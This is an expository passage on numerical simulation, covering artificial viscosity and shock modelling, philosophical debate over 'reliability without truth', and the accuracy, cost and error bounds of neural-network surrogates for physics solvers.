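Here u is the gas's speed relative to the shock, u₀ and u₁ are its values ahead of and behind the shock, and γ is a property of the gas, equal to 1.4 for air. The solution is half a sine wave that descends from u₀ to u₁ over a distance of πΔx√(2c/(γ + 1)). For air with c = 2, that is 4.1 cells, and the middle four-fifths of the change occurs within 2.4 cells. The distance doesn't depend on u₀ or u₁, so it is the same for weak and strong shocks. If the friction were proportional to du/dx, a weak shock would cover many more cells than a strong one.

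The simulation gets the shock's speed and the jump across it right because q is zero wherever the velocity is uniform, as it is on both sides of the shock. The equations that balance mass, momentum and energy between a point well ahead of the shock and a point well behind it are therefore the same with q as without it. For example, if a shock enters gas at rest and doubles its density, conservation of mass alone requires the shock to travel at twice the speed of the gas behind it, whatever happens inside the layer. The false term distorts only the interior of the shock, which isn't needed to calculate when a blast will reach a wall or how hard it will push.

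### What the false term costs

The quadratic term reduces the ripples but doesn't remove them all. In 1955 Rolf Landshoff, also at Los Alamos, proposed adding a second term proportional to du/dx, and most programs of this type now use both. Where the velocity changes gently, the second term is stronger than the quadratic one, so it helps with leftover ripples but also adds a first-order error to smooth parts of the flow. Users often set the two coefficients by trial and error. Margolin and Lloyd-Ronning remark that a computed shock has no correct shape. People want it to be both narrow and free of ripples, but have to trade one against the other.

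William Noh, of Livermore Laboratory, found an error that is harder to remove. In Noh's test problem, cold gas runs into a wall and a shock travels back from it. The gas behind the shock should have the same temperature everywhere, but simulations with artificial viscosity make it too hot next to the wall, an error called *wall heating*. Noh insisted that the error is already present in the exact solution of the differential equations once they include q, so a better discretisation cannot remove it. A finer grid doesn't help much either, because the cell width is the only length in the problem, and halving it makes the hot layer half as thick but just as hot. Noh reduced the error by adding another false term, an artificial heat conduction, though few programs use it.

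The simulation can also get the jump itself wrong, even if the program conserves everything exactly. The argument above assumed a steady shock, but the width of the shock depends on the size of the cells, so a shock that passes from narrow cells to wide ones changes shape.

Artificial viscosity adds blurring, but programmers also add false terms to counteract blurring. A grid spreads out a small whirlpool for the same reason it spreads out a puff of smoke, so an aircraft's trailing vortices may fade from a simulation long before they would in the air. In *vorticity confinement*, which Steinhoff and Underhill published in 1994, the program applies a force that carries rotation back towards the centre of each vortex, so that the vortex stays a few cells wide. Real air contains no such force. The user sets its strength, and too strong a force will preserve vortices that should fade.

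### When the truncation error does the work

Turbulence poses the same problem as a shock, but throughout the flow instead of in one thin layer. Large eddies break up into smaller and smaller ones until viscosity turns their motion into heat. The *Reynolds number*, the speed of the flow times its size divided by the viscosity, determines how small the smallest eddies are relative to the flow. According to Schmidt-Brückner (2025), in *Large eddy simulations in astrophysics*, the computation needed to follow every eddy grows as the cube of the Reynolds number. For the churning outer layer of the Sun, this comes to roughly 10⁴² operations, which would take a computer performing 10¹⁸ operations per second more than two million times the age of the universe.

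In a *large-eddy simulation*, researchers compute only the eddies large enough for the grid to resolve and add a model of how the smaller ones affect them, mainly by draining their energy. Rider (2006), in *Effective Subgrid Modeling from the ILES Simulation of Compressible Turbulence*, recounts that the meteorologist Joseph Smagorinsky devised the first such model by extending to three dimensions the artificial viscosity that von Neumann and Richtmyer had used to smear shocks. Adams and Stolz (2002) note that the basic form of Smagorinsky's model reduces to artificial viscosity in one dimension.

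From the 1970s, programmers got round Godunov's theorem by letting a scheme's weights depend on the flow, so that the scheme is second-order accurate where the flow is smooth and closer to upwind where it is steep. Jay Boris and others then found that these schemes often gave believable turbulence without a turbulence model. Simulating turbulence this way is now called *implicit large-eddy simulation*. It works for several of these schemes because the truncation error in their modified equations contains a quadratic viscosity of Richtmyer's form, which drains energy at the scale of the grid much as small eddies would.

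Rider reports a test against measurements of turbulence dying away in a wind tunnel. On fairly coarse grids, the implicit simulations reproduced the loss of energy, its distribution among eddies of different sizes and the spread of velocities. They also matched the flow's *intermittency*, its tendency to come in bursts, far better than the conventional turbulence models that the experimenters had tried. Rider helped develop the theory behind the method, so he is not a neutral judge, but the simulations were compared with a real fluid. The method works because eddies pass energy mainly to eddies of similar size, so if the grid is fine enough, the statistics of the large eddies depend little on what finally removes the energy. Schmidt-Brückner adds that in most astrophysical programs the numerical friction is already so strong that adding an explicit model changes little.

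The reasoning fails when the small eddies control the result. When two neutron stars merge, turbulence stretches and folds their magnetic field, strengthening it enormously. At first the field grows fastest at the smallest scales, where numerical friction causes the most error. Simulations without a model gave faster growth every time the grid became finer, and even the final strength of the field had not fully settled. With an explicit model, as Schmidt-Brückner describes, Carlos Palenzuela and colleagues used cells twice as wide and obtained the same final field strength as on the finest grid they could run. By the rule for halving cells, such a run needs about a sixteenth of the computation. However, they had tuned the model by boosting the terms that strengthen the field and weakening or dropping those that would have added to the numerical friction.

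An implicit simulation also doesn't separately track the energy of turbulence too small for its grid to resolve, which users sometimes need to know. The pressure from this turbulence helps support interstellar gas against its own gravity, and so affects how many stars form. Schmidt and Federrath (2010), in *A Fluid-Dynamical Subgrid Scale Model for Highly Compressible Astrophysical Turbulence*, found no straightforward way to estimate this pressure directly from the resolved flow, and recommend computing it with an explicit model.

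### Winsberg's "reliability without truth"

The philosopher Eric Winsberg calls assumptions like artificial viscosity *falsifications*. They are contrary to fact, but modellers include them because they make the results more reliable. (The term is unrelated to Karl Popper's falsification, which means refuting a theory by evidence.) Winsberg uses these assumptions to attack the no-miracles argument for scientific realism.

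The argument's rule of inference is that an assumption is true if it plays a part in successful predictions. In this simple form, the rule is easy to refute, because the caloric theory of heat was false but made some good predictions. Winsberg therefore grants the realist several qualifications. The successes must be varied and specific enough that luck cannot explain them. The assumption must contribute to them, not merely appear in the same theory. The realist need only conclude that the assumption is approximately true.

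Artificial viscosity meets the conditions. Physicists have relied on it since the late 1940s for a wide range of flows with shocks, and the predictions are definite numbers, such as a shock's speed and the pressure behind it. It contributes to these predictions, because the ripples return without it. By the rule, gases should have at least roughly this viscosity, but they don't. Its strength depends on the spacing of the simulation's grid, and in the example above it was too large by a factor of thousands. Winsberg concludes that a principle can have "reliability without truth", and that the rule behind the no-miracles argument is therefore unsound.

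Winsberg also points out that people often simulate because they have few measurements, so they cannot check each new result against the world. The program gets some of its credibility from the governing equation and the rest from the techniques used to build it, which have earned trust of their own by working in earlier cases. On this view, a programmer trusts artificial viscosity much as an experimenter trusts a familiar instrument.

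A realist can answer that the false viscosity's success is no miracle, because we know why it works. The conservation laws fix the shock's speed and the jump across it, and any sufficiently strong friction will suppress the ripples. Realists believe in both the conservation laws and the existence of friction in shocks. This is a good explanation, and physicists accept the claims it rests on. But a realist who gives it admits that an assumption can be indispensable to a success and still be false, and so gives up the rule that Winsberg attacked. The realist then needs some criterion besides success for deciding which parts of a successful model to believe.

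### Is artificial viscosity false after all?

Len Margolin, a physicist at Los Alamos, disputes the premise that everyone else in this argument shares. A cell in a simulation usually holds an average over its volume, not the value at a point. Margolin's *Finite scale equations for compressible fluid flow* (2008) shows that if the fluid obeys the Navier–Stokes equations at every point, the averages obey slightly different equations, because the average of a product is not the product of the averages.

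Suppose that the velocity rises steadily from −10 metres per second at one side of a cell to +10 at the other. The average velocity is zero and so is its square, but the average of the squared velocity is 33. The flow of momentum depends on the squared velocity, so a program that uses only the average misses some of it. For smooth quantities B and C averaged over a length L, with the averages written in angle brackets, the general rule is

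⟨BC⟩ = ⟨B⟩⟨C⟩ + (L²/12)(d⟨B⟩/dx)(d⟨C⟩/dx) + smaller terms.

Setting both B and C equal to the velocity and multiplying by the density gives an extra pressure of ρ(L²/12)(du/dx)². This is Richtmyer's formula with the averaging length L in place of the cell width and c equal to 1/12.

The term has a physical meaning. If the edges of a parcel of gas move so that its total mass stays constant, gas still crosses them in both directions. Equal masses cross each way, but they carry different amounts of momentum and energy. On this reading, q describes an exchange of momentum between neighbouring volumes, and *The reality of artificial viscosity*, a later paper by Margolin, presents it as a physical phenomenon.

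The theory also explains Noh's hot wall. Gas that carries momentum across the edge of a cell must carry heat as well, so the averaged equations contain a heat-conduction term similar to the one Noh added. A program with only the viscosity accounts for the momentum that crosses between cells but not the heat. Explaining a fault that the original inventors had not foreseen counts in the theory's favour.

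Others have reached comparable results with other methods. *Analytical closure to the spatially-filtered Euler equations for shock-dominated flows* (2023) smooths the equations for a gas without viscosity and uses the known jump across a shock to work out the missing terms. With these terms, a simple program simulated shocks in one and two dimensions without excessive blurring. Agdestein, Verstappen and Sanderse (2025), in *Exact closure for discrete large-eddy simulation*, treat the grid itself as the averaging operation and can compute the exact missing stress if they have a fully resolved simulation.

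All this makes the quadratic term look much less arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the viscosity used in actual programs correctly describes averages. The coefficient is too large. Margolin derives 1/12, Margolin and Lloyd-Ronning write 1/4, and programmers use about 2. A viscosity that strong would be right for averages over three to five cells, but the program treats its numbers as averages over one. Programmers also tend to switch the term off where the gas is expanding, although the derived term is present there too. And the theory doesn't account for Landshoff's linear term, which Margolin and Lloyd-Ronning call heavy-handed.

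The derivation is also weakest in the case that matters here, because it expands the flow in a series, which requires the flow to be smooth. Margolin concedes that this step is not justified over large distances when the flow contains shocks or turbulence. To reach those distances, Margolin assumes that averages over one length are smooth enough to expand over twice that length, and repeats the step. This assumption is reasonable because averaging smooths the flow, but nobody has proved it for a shock.

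### Which model describes a shock worse?

The Navier–Stokes equations are themselves inaccurate inside a shock. In 1922 Richard Becker solved them for a shock and found a layer about one mean free path thick, too thin for the assumptions behind the equations to hold. Decades later, experiments showed that real shocks are about twice as wide as the equations predict. Margolin and Lloyd-Ronning report that the finite-scale equations have had some success in matching the measured widths and shapes. They speculate that the discrete equations may describe nature better than the continuous ones on scales much larger than a mean free path.

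In an ordinary engineering calculation, adding a false term can't make the profile of a shock more accurate than the Navier–Stokes equations would. With millimetre cells, the computed shock is about four millimetres thick, roughly 16,000 times too wide, while the Navier–Stokes equations are wrong by a factor of two. The finite-scale equations' success with measured profiles does not carry over to such a grid, because it relied on an averaging length that a physicist can choose to suit a real shock. But for the average pressure in a millimetre cell, an equation for averages can be the better description, because putting averages into an equation written for points leaves out the exchange between cells.

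Christopher Pincock, another philosopher of science, has argued that the continuous equation is sometimes the idealization and a discrete one the more faithful description. Engineers, for example, describe cars on a motorway by a continuous density, in which the tail of a jam is a shock. If cars arrive at 30 metres per second with 20 to the kilometre, and stand in the jam at 150 to the kilometre, counting cars gives a tail that moves backwards at 4.6 metres per second. The answer is good, but real traffic doesn't have a density at every point of the road, so a model that follows separate cars is closer to the truth. Gases are made of separate molecules too, but this gives little reason to think the usual grid is more faithful than the continuous equation, because the grid's cells correspond to nothing in the gas.

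A more literal description doesn't always explain more, either. Batterman (2009), in *Idealization and modeling*, argues that physicists cannot fully understand some phenomena, such as the formation of shocks, from a completely detailed account, and that explaining them requires the continuum. If he is right, the continuous equation could still explain a shock better even where another model predicts its width more accurately.

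Margolin's theory therefore defends part of artificial viscosity against Winsberg's charge, because the quadratic form is close to true of averages. A realist may say that this is why the form has lasted. Winsberg can reply that programmers relied on it for half a century before anyone derived it in this way, and that they still use a coefficient the derivation does not give. Landshoff's linear term and vorticity confinement support Winsberg better, because both improve results but neither corresponds to anything in the fluid under the finite-scale theory.

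## How does a neural network stand in for an expensive physics calculation?

Artificial viscosity lets a solver use a coarser grid, but the solver must still repeat every time step whenever an input changes. This is a serious obstacle when a job needs very many runs. Nuclear physicists, for example, cannot derive all the constants in their models of the forces between protons and neutrons, so they adjust the constants until the computed properties of nuclei match experiments. According to Cook's doctoral thesis, *Parametric Matrix Models for Emulation in Nuclear and Many-Body Physics* (2026), this takes hundreds of thousands to millions of trial calculations, and a single one can take hours or days on a computing cluster.

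Cook argues that there are too few measurements to skip the theory and fit a network directly to them, since even a very generous estimate of what physicists could ever measure about all known nuclei comes to about 100,000 numbers. A solver can produce as many examples as the budget allows, although every example contains the solver's own errors.

### Training, step by step

*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (Saves, Palar and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers choose a set of inputs, run the solver on each, fit the surrogate to the results, and measure its error on separate runs. *TURTLES* (Platenburg, Kassaï Koupaï and colleagues, 2026) applies this procedure to the turbulent wake behind a long rod in a stream of air.

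They varied four inputs: the proportions of the rod's cross-section, how rounded it is, its angle to the stream, and the Reynolds number. Trying ten values of each in every combination would have taken 10,000 runs. They instead chose 400 combinations with a Sobol' sequence, a rule that spreads points evenly by placing each new one in a gap left by the earlier ones.

The solver then computed all 400 flows by implicit large-eddy simulation, in which truncation error approximates the effect of the smallest eddies. For each flow, it saved 400 snapshots of pressure, density and velocity at 3 to 11 million points.

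To fit a network, one needs a single number that measures how badly it does on the examples, called the *loss*. A common choice is the average relative error,

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ‖uᵢ − ûᵢ(θ)‖ / ‖uᵢ‖,

where θ stands for all the network's adjustable numbers, uᵢ is the solver's answer to example i, ûᵢ is the network's answer, and the double bars measure the overall size of a field. If the solver gives drag forces of 200 and 300 newtons and the network gives 210 and 285, both are off by 5% and the loss is 0.05. The training program works out how the loss would respond to a slight change in each adjustable number, shifts all of them a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Platenburg and colleagues used the squared error in the predicted change from one snapshot to the next. They made 100,000 such adjustments to each network, which took about 20 hours on one graphics processor (GPU),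 a chip that does many simple calculations at once.

They trained on 320 of the runs, set aside 40 to check progress, and kept 40 for the final test. Holding out whole runs matters because neighbouring snapshots of one flow are so alike that a network trained on one would do well on the next without learning anything about new flows.

The best of four network designs had a relative error of about 7% on the first snapshot after the start of an unfamiliar flow. The networks then predicted the rest of the run, using their own output as input. The errors below are divided by the flow's variation about its average, so a network that predicted the average everywhere would have an error of 1.

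| | Error, steps 1–50 | Error, steps 301–399 | GPU-seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM-PDE | 0.46 | 0.79 | 1,073 |
| UPT | 0.65 | 5.12 | 835 |
| Transolver++ | 2.33 | 31.24 | 1,148 |
| GINO | 3.18 | 33.12 | 4,097 |
| Solver | – | – | 13,160 |

The solver needs 3 to 16 times as much computation as the networks, but three of the four networks end up far less accurate than the average would be. All four had the same limited training, and GINO was still improving when its training stopped, so these are not the best results the designs could reach.

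### What the network replaces

Surrogates differ in how much of the calculation they take over. The simplest kind turns a few parameters into one output. Cook, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PMM-IMSRG emulator for the nuclear equation of state with quantified uncertainties*, built one for nuclear matter, the dense material of neutron stars. Its inputs include four constants of the force among three nucleons, the density and the share of protons, and its output is the energy per nucleon. In quantum theory, the possible energies are the eigenvalues of a matrix, numbers that one can calculate from its entries. Here the matrix depends on the constants c₁ to c₄ in a simple way:

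H = H₀ + c₁V₁ + c₂V₂ + c₃V₃ + c₄V₄.

The matrices in the full calculation are enormous. The emulator keeps the formula but uses small matrices, and training adjusts their entries until the lowest eigenvalue matches the full result. Other learned functions account for the density and the share of protons. A prediction then requires only arithmetic on small matrices. A million full calculations, at an hour each, would take about 114 years if run one after another.

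*Neutron drip line in calcium isotopes from a chiral interaction* (2025) uses another nuclear emulator, which combines a set of full solutions instead of training a network. It came within 1% of 200 exact calculations for an oxygen nucleus. *Global Framework for Emulation of Nuclear Calculations* (2025) trains a neural network on many oxygen isotopes together. Its typical errors in binding energy were 0.28 to 0.69 million electronvolts (MeV), compared with 2.5 to 8.1 MeV for decision trees fitted to each isotope separately. For ordinary oxygen-16 the error was 0.34 MeV, about 0.3% of the energy that binds the nucleus. Sharing information between isotopes probably helped, but the comparison doesn't show how much because the two types of model also differ.

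A *neural operator* takes a whole function as input and returns another. Given a map of how easily water passes through each part of a rock, for example, it predicts the pressure everywhere. The best-known design, the *Fourier neural operator*, breaks the input into waves, discards the shortest, mixes the rest using learned numbers, and adds them up again. It also applies a simpler learned rule at each point, passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function, and repeats these steps several times. Because the learned numbers apply to waves, not grid points, the same network runs on grids of different spacing, though not necessarily with the same accuracy. Rowan (2026), in *From Inverse Problems to Neural Operators*, points out that an ordinary governing equation is also a map from inputs to outputs that people fit to data. The equation's form is already set, so there may be only two numbers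 to fit, such as a diffusion rate and a reaction rate, whereas a neural operator must also learn the form of the map from examples.

The networks in the rod experiment are *one-step predictors*, which can take much longer steps than a solver. *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (Huang and Stuart, 2026) studied a two-dimensional flow in which a solver with 64 points along each side needed 128 steps to cover a period that a network covered in one. But errors in each prediction feed into later ones. Training the network on two or three steps in a row slows the growth of these errors but does not stop it.

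Researchers can also keep the solver and train a network to do part of its job, such as correcting the error of a coarse grid. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes HINTS, a method for equations that are solved by repeatedly improving an approximate answer. Standard improvement steps quickly remove errors that vary over a few grid points but are slow to remove broad, smooth ones. Networks tend to learn broad, smooth patterns first, so HINTS alternates standard steps with network corrections, and it reaches the full precision of the computer in cases where either alone stalls. If such a program stops only once the residual (the amount by which the answer fails to satisfy the discretised equations) is small, a poor network makes the calculation slower without making the answer worse.

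In simulations of molecules and materials, the quantum-mechanical calculation of the forces on the atoms usually takes the most computing time. Researchers run this calculation for many arrangements of atoms and train a network to predict the energy of each arrangement, typically by adding up a contribution from each atom that depends on its neighbours. The force on an atom is then the rate at which the predicted energy falls as the atom moves. A simulation that uses these forces conserves the sum of the kinetic energy and the predicted energy, apart from errors caused by the time steps. If a network predicts forces directly, the simulation may not conserve energy, because the forces may not correspond to any energy function.

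### Networks trained on the equation itself

A *physics-informed neural network*, or PINN, needs no solver runs. It takes a position and a time as input and returns the solution there. For the advection equation, the training program differentiates the network's output and computes the residual

r = ∂û/∂t + c ∂û/∂x

at many points. The loss is the average of r² plus a penalty for missing the starting and boundary values. A PINN is therefore a way to solve an equation, not an imitation of a solver, and in its basic form it must be trained again for each new starting state.

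A low loss does not guarantee an accurate answer, for the same reason that a small backward error doesn't. Any constant satisfies the advection equation exactly, so a network could match the starting profile and then quickly go flat. Its residual would be large only during that brief change, and the loss would stay low if the chosen points mostly missed it. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reports that PINNs are orders of magnitude slower than standard solvers when the equation and its data are fully known, and that they often fail even on simple problems. PINNs have had some success inferring unknown quantities from scattered measurements, though apparently no more than older methods. Networks trained on the equation are most useful when it has many variables. Huang and colleagues cite solutions in hundreds of dimensions,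 where no grid is possible.

### When does a surrogate pay for itself?

A surrogate's speed per run doesn't include the computing time needed to build it. Suppose that one run of a solver takes 100 hours of computing, and that a team uses 2,000 runs to produce training data and another 10,000 hours to fit the network. The team has used 210,000 hours before the first prediction. If the network's running time is negligible, each use saves 100 hours, so the team recovers the time it took to build the surrogate after 2,100 uses.

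The network is less accurate than the solver, however. If its user can accept its errors, the user could also accept those of a coarser grid. Suppose that a coarse run with the same error takes 5 hours. Each use of the network then saves only 5 hours, and it takes 42,000 uses to recover the cost. In general, the break-even number is

A neural network saves computing time overall once it has been used more than N* times, where N* = (number of solver runs used for training × computing time per run + computing time for fitting) / (computing time of an equally accurate solver run − computing time of a network run).

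If the network took one hour per prediction, the break-even point of 2,100 predictions would barely change, but the one of 42,000 would rise to 52,500. At five hours per prediction, the network in the second case would never make up for the hours spent preparing it. Trying twenty network designs at 10,000 hours each would raise the 42,000 to 80,000. Researchers who already have the training runs for another reason can leave them out, which lowers the 42,000 to 2,000. The break-even point also matters less to someone who needs an answer in seconds and can prepare the network in advance.

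Huang and colleagues apply this reasoning to the paper that introduced the Fourier neural operator. Its network computed a flow in 0.005 seconds, 440 times faster than the solver's 2.2 seconds, but producing the data and training the network took about 12 hours. The paper's main application, a statistical study with 30,000 evaluations, took about 12 hours in total with the network and just over 18 with the solver, so the network was 1.5 times faster overall.

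For the rod's wake, the 320 training runs and the fitting took about 4.3 million GPU-seconds. The most accurate network would save that much computation after replacing the full solver about 350 times. But a simulation on a grid with cells twice as wide takes about a sixteenth of the full solver's computation, or roughly 820 GPU-seconds, compared with 1,073 for the network. If the coarser simulation were at least as accurate as the network, training the network would save no computation.

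### Weak baselines

A solver that is slower than it needs to be is a *weak baseline* for judging a neural network's speed. McGreivy and Hakim set two rules for avoiding weak baselines. The network and the solver should be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the solver should be an efficient one for the equation being solved. Without the first rule, one could claim a large speedup just by running the same solver at a coarser resolution.

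McGreivy and Hakim then looked for every paper up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with a standard method. They left out PINNs, which they already considered slower, as well as weather models and some standard treatments of turbulence. They collected 358 candidates from the publications of 258 researchers and from papers that cited two well-known articles, and 82 qualified. Of these, 76 claimed to beat the standard method. They judged that 60 of the 76 broke at least one rule, 14 made a fair comparison and 2 were doubtful.

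They also repeated ten of the comparisons with better solvers, and the solver did better in seven. The Fourier neural operator was still faster, but by a factor of 7 instead of 1,000. If that factor also held for the statistical study with 30,000 evaluations, the better solver would finish it in under 20 minutes, compared with 12 hours for the network including training. Another of the ten comparisons tested a learned correction for coarse simulations of turbulence, a type of method for which Huang and colleagues consider the evidence strongest. Its 80-fold speed-up disappeared, and it was slightly slower than a solver that represents the flow as a sum of waves.

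Two people made these judgements, and the ten repeated cases were mostly equations in one or two dimensions on simple domains, where standard solvers perform best. So the review shows that the published speed-ups were unreliable, but not that networks are generally slower. It also found signs that researchers underreport unfavourable comparisons. The abstracts of 61 of the 76 favourable papers mentioned speed or computing requirements relative to standard methods, but only 5 of 60 abstracts on PINNs did.

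### What newer benchmarks show

More recent studies use more carefully chosen baselines. Huang and Stuart compared neural operators with well-matched solvers on three problems, excluding the computation needed for training so as to favour the networks. At low to moderate accuracy, the networks were faster on all three, for different reasons. For water in porous rock, the network did more arithmetic than the solver, but in a form that suits modern chips. It was slightly faster than the solver on an ordinary processor and about ten times faster again on a GPU, though the solver ran only on a single processor core. For the two-dimensional flow, the network was about ten times faster on the same kind of hardware because it took fewer steps.

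The third problem was to predict the air pressure on the surface of a car. The network did this with an error of 12% to 13.5%, without computing the air farther from the surface. A standard solver with 22 million cells took 31 minutes on 256 processor cores to get within 12%. However, Huang and Stuart measured the solver's error against a longer run of the same solver, and the network's against an existing collection of simulations. When they required high accuracy, the solvers outperformed the networks on all three problems.

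*Performance of Neural and Polynomial Operator Surrogates* (2026) concludes from earlier comparisons that no network design is best for every problem. Huang and colleagues found that the choice of test problems can reverse a ranking. The Fourier neural operator beat the U-Net, a design borrowed from image processing, on all eleven tasks in one published collection but on only 20% of those in another.

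*Breakeven complexity* (Zhang, Marwah and colleagues, 2026) measured the break-even number for eight models, comparing each with the fastest solver run that had the same error. On simple problems without walls or obstacles, the networks often needed hundreds of thousands of uses to break even. For flows past several obstacles, a few thousand were typically enough. The solver could use a much coarser grid on the simple problems before its error grew, but with obstacles, coarsening the grid enough to run just 10% faster raised the error sharply. Zhang and colleagues tested coarser grids with only one solver program for the obstacle flows, and another might have done better. They also didn't count the general training that four of the models had received beforehand.

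Huang and colleagues found a seemingly opposite trend in tests on porous rock, where the break-even number rose from about 30,000 to 900,000 when they refined the network's grid from 64 to 512 points along each side. The finer grid made the network slower but no more accurate, so a coarse solver run could still match it. Both results depend on how much computation a solver needs to match the network's accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues made their problems harder by adding dimensions, lengthening the runs or raising the Reynolds number, equally accurate solver runs took much more computation and the break-even number fell. But the networks' errors also rose, so the surrogates broke even soonest on the problems where they were least accurate.

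## Can a neural network's error be shrunk and bounded as a grid's can?

The user of a convergent solver can halve the grid spacing and estimate the error from the gap between the two answers. A trained network has no equivalent setting. Its user can train a larger network or use more solver runs, but the result is a different network that may be no more accurate. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) lists the obstacles. Mathematicians know convergence rates for only some kinds of learned model, there is no general rule for enlarging a network as the data grow, and the error often stops falling because training gets stuck on a poor set of weights. Training also involves chance, so the gap between two networks is a poor guide to the error of either, and Richardson extrapolation becomes unreliable.

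Some learned models come closer to a grid in how their error shrinks. Many models of the forces between atoms add up terms from a *complete basis*, a list of functions that together can reproduce any interaction within a given range, much as enough waves can reproduce any curve. Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, report that the error falls as a power of the number of terms, of training examples and of training steps. But this is an observed pattern, whereas the order of Euler's method follows from a series expansion.

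### What approximation theorems and held-out tests guarantee

The classic approximation theorems establish that some network can approximate any given continuous map on a bounded region as closely as one likes. Newer theorems also give the size of network required, and for many maps the error falls much faster with size than it does for older methods. These theorems establish only that suitable weights exist, and researchers still have to find them from a limited number of solver runs.

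*Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (2021) showed that this can be far harder. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, extended the result to networks that turn one function into another. They considered all the maps that networks of modest size can approximate well, and asked how quickly a learning method's error is sure to fall as the number N of training runs grows. For the root-mean-square error, no method can guarantee a rate better than about 1/√N. At that rate, cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many runs, whereas a second-order solver needs steps about a third as long. For the largest error over a whole set of inputs, no method can guarantee a rate of even a small power of 1/N, because even a small network can represent a narrow spike that the training examples miss entirely.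 These limits come from the hardest maps in the class. A particular physical problem may be much easier, but proving that requires knowing more about it.

A held-out test estimates the average error on inputs like those in the test. It doesn't bound the error of any single prediction, and it is a poor guide to other kinds of input. *Conformal intervals*, error bars whose width comes from the network's errors on held-out runs, have the same limits. If new inputs come from the same source as those runs, 90% intervals will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time on average. Dovelos (2026), in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, tried them on networks that predict the electrical resistance of the blood and tissue around a heart catheter. Outside the range of the training data, the 90% intervals contained the right answer in none of 14 tests.

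### Running a network on a finer grid

Neural operators can run on grids of different spacing, so they seem to have a grid to refine. "Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations" introduced one such operator and reported that, when trained on coarse grids, it could predict accurately on finer ones, an ability known as *zero-shot super-resolution*.

The main obstacle is *aliasing*. A grid of r points can represent waves of at most r/2 cycles. On eight evenly spaced points, a wave of seven cycles can take the same values as a wave of one cycle. This can also happen inside a network. Suppose a layer squares the input cos 3x, which makes three cycles across the grid. The square is ½ + ½ cos 6x. Sixteen points can represent six cycles, but on eight points the six-cycle wave looks like a two-cycle one. The next layer therefore receives different waves on the two grids,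 and weights that suit one grid may not suit the other.

In *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025) trained Fourier neural operators on three standard problems: water seeping through porous rock, the Burgers equation (a one-dimensional model of a flow that steepens into a shock) and the Navier–Stokes equations. Data on a finer grid usually has both more points and shorter waves, so they tested the two changes separately. First, they removed all waves shorter than a fixed cutoff from the rock data and trained networks at 16, 32, 64 and 128 points per side. When they ran these networks on the other grids, the predictions contained short waves that the data did not. They then kept the grid at 128 points per side and varied the cutoff. The networks again made large errors in the short waves, even when the test data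 had fewer of them than the training data.

They then changed both together, as a user would. Across the test grids, the loss varied by a factor of 1 for the rock problem, 2 for Burgers and 10 for Navier–Stokes. Taken literally, a factor of 1 means the loss for the rock hardly changed, yet a network trained at 16 points produced visible stripes at 128. Short waves can add little to an average error and still spoil a local slope, which determines how fast the water flows. In the Navier–Stokes problem, the false waves also built up from one predicted step to the next.

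Two earlier proposals for preventing this did not work. Penalising the networks during training for violating the governing equation made the predictions worse, and a heavier penalty did more harm. Networks restricted to the waves in their training data avoided aliasing, but could not predict shorter waves. Sakarvadia and colleagues had more success training each network on all four grids at once. Most of the examples can be coarse. If 70% of the rock examples have 16 points per side and 10% have each of the finer grids, the average example has about 2,300 points, compared with 16,384 on the finest grid. Networks trained on this mixture remained competitive at every resolution, but the method still relies on examples from the finest grid.

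Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, showed that, in general, no other learning method can manage without those examples. They constructed a class of simple linear maps whose outputs agree at the training grid's points but differ in between. A single example is enough to learn such a map perfectly on the training grid. But if the size of the input always lies between a and 1, then on a grid m times finer every method has a mean squared error of at least (a²/4)(1 − 1/m) for some map in the class. With a = 1 and a grid twice as fine, this bound is 0.125, however many examples the method uses.

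Physical quantities seldom vary so wildly. Suppose that the true and predicted outputs both change by at most c times the distance between any two points. In one dimension, the mean squared error on any finer grid is then at most

2E + 8c²/N²,

where E is the mean squared error on the training grid and N is its number of points. Doubling N cuts the second term to a quarter, but the spacing of the finer grid doesn't appear at all. Under these conditions, a user can refine the grid after training without making this bound worse, but can lower the bound only by retraining. The stripes in the rock predictions are compatible with this result, because a prediction full of short waves has a large c. The bound is also of little use near a shock, where c is enormous, and in this form it assumes that the network receives the whole input function rather than samples of it.

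### Learning the solver's errors

A network trained on solver output can also learn the solver's truncation error. Mohan, Chattopadhyay and Miller (2024), in *What You See is Not What You Get*, studied *neural differential equations*, which compute the known terms of an equation numerically and use a network to supply an unknown one. They solved the Burgers equation, which has an advection term, for the flow carrying itself along, and a viscous term. Their solver used a first-order scheme for advection. They then treated the viscous term as unknown and trained a small network to supply it, using a single run with a top speed of 2. One version of the model kept the solver's first-order scheme for advection, and another used a sixth-order scheme, which is far more accurate for smooth flows.

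The version with the more accurate, sixth-order scheme did worse. Its predictions oscillated even for the training run and broke down completely at a top speed of 13. The version with the matching scheme misplaced the shock at higher speeds, but it remained stable and kept most of the flow's shape. The modified equation suggests a reason. A first-order scheme of this kind adds a false diffusion of about half the speed times the cell width. The cells were 0.063 wide, so at a speed of 2 the false diffusion was about 0.063, about twice the real viscosity of 0.03. In the matching version, the known term produces this diffusion, in proportion to the speed. In the sixth-order version, the network has to produce it, and at a speed of 10 it would need to produce five times as much as in training.

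This may not be the whole explanation, because the sixth-order scheme, like the Lax–Wendroff method, tends to produce ripples at a shock whatever the network has learned. Mohan and colleagues checked that none of their combinations of schemes was unstable, but a stable scheme can still produce ripples. However, they found the same pattern in an equation for ocean waves, where they estimated how strongly each trained model magnifies small errors over 100 steps. The factor was about 20 with matching schemes and 60 with different ones, and doubling the wave speed raised it to about 300 for the mismatched model. Each network had only three hidden layers of 20 units and was trained on data from one run. The experiments therefore show that networks can absorb truncation error, but not how much a large network trained on varied data would absorb.

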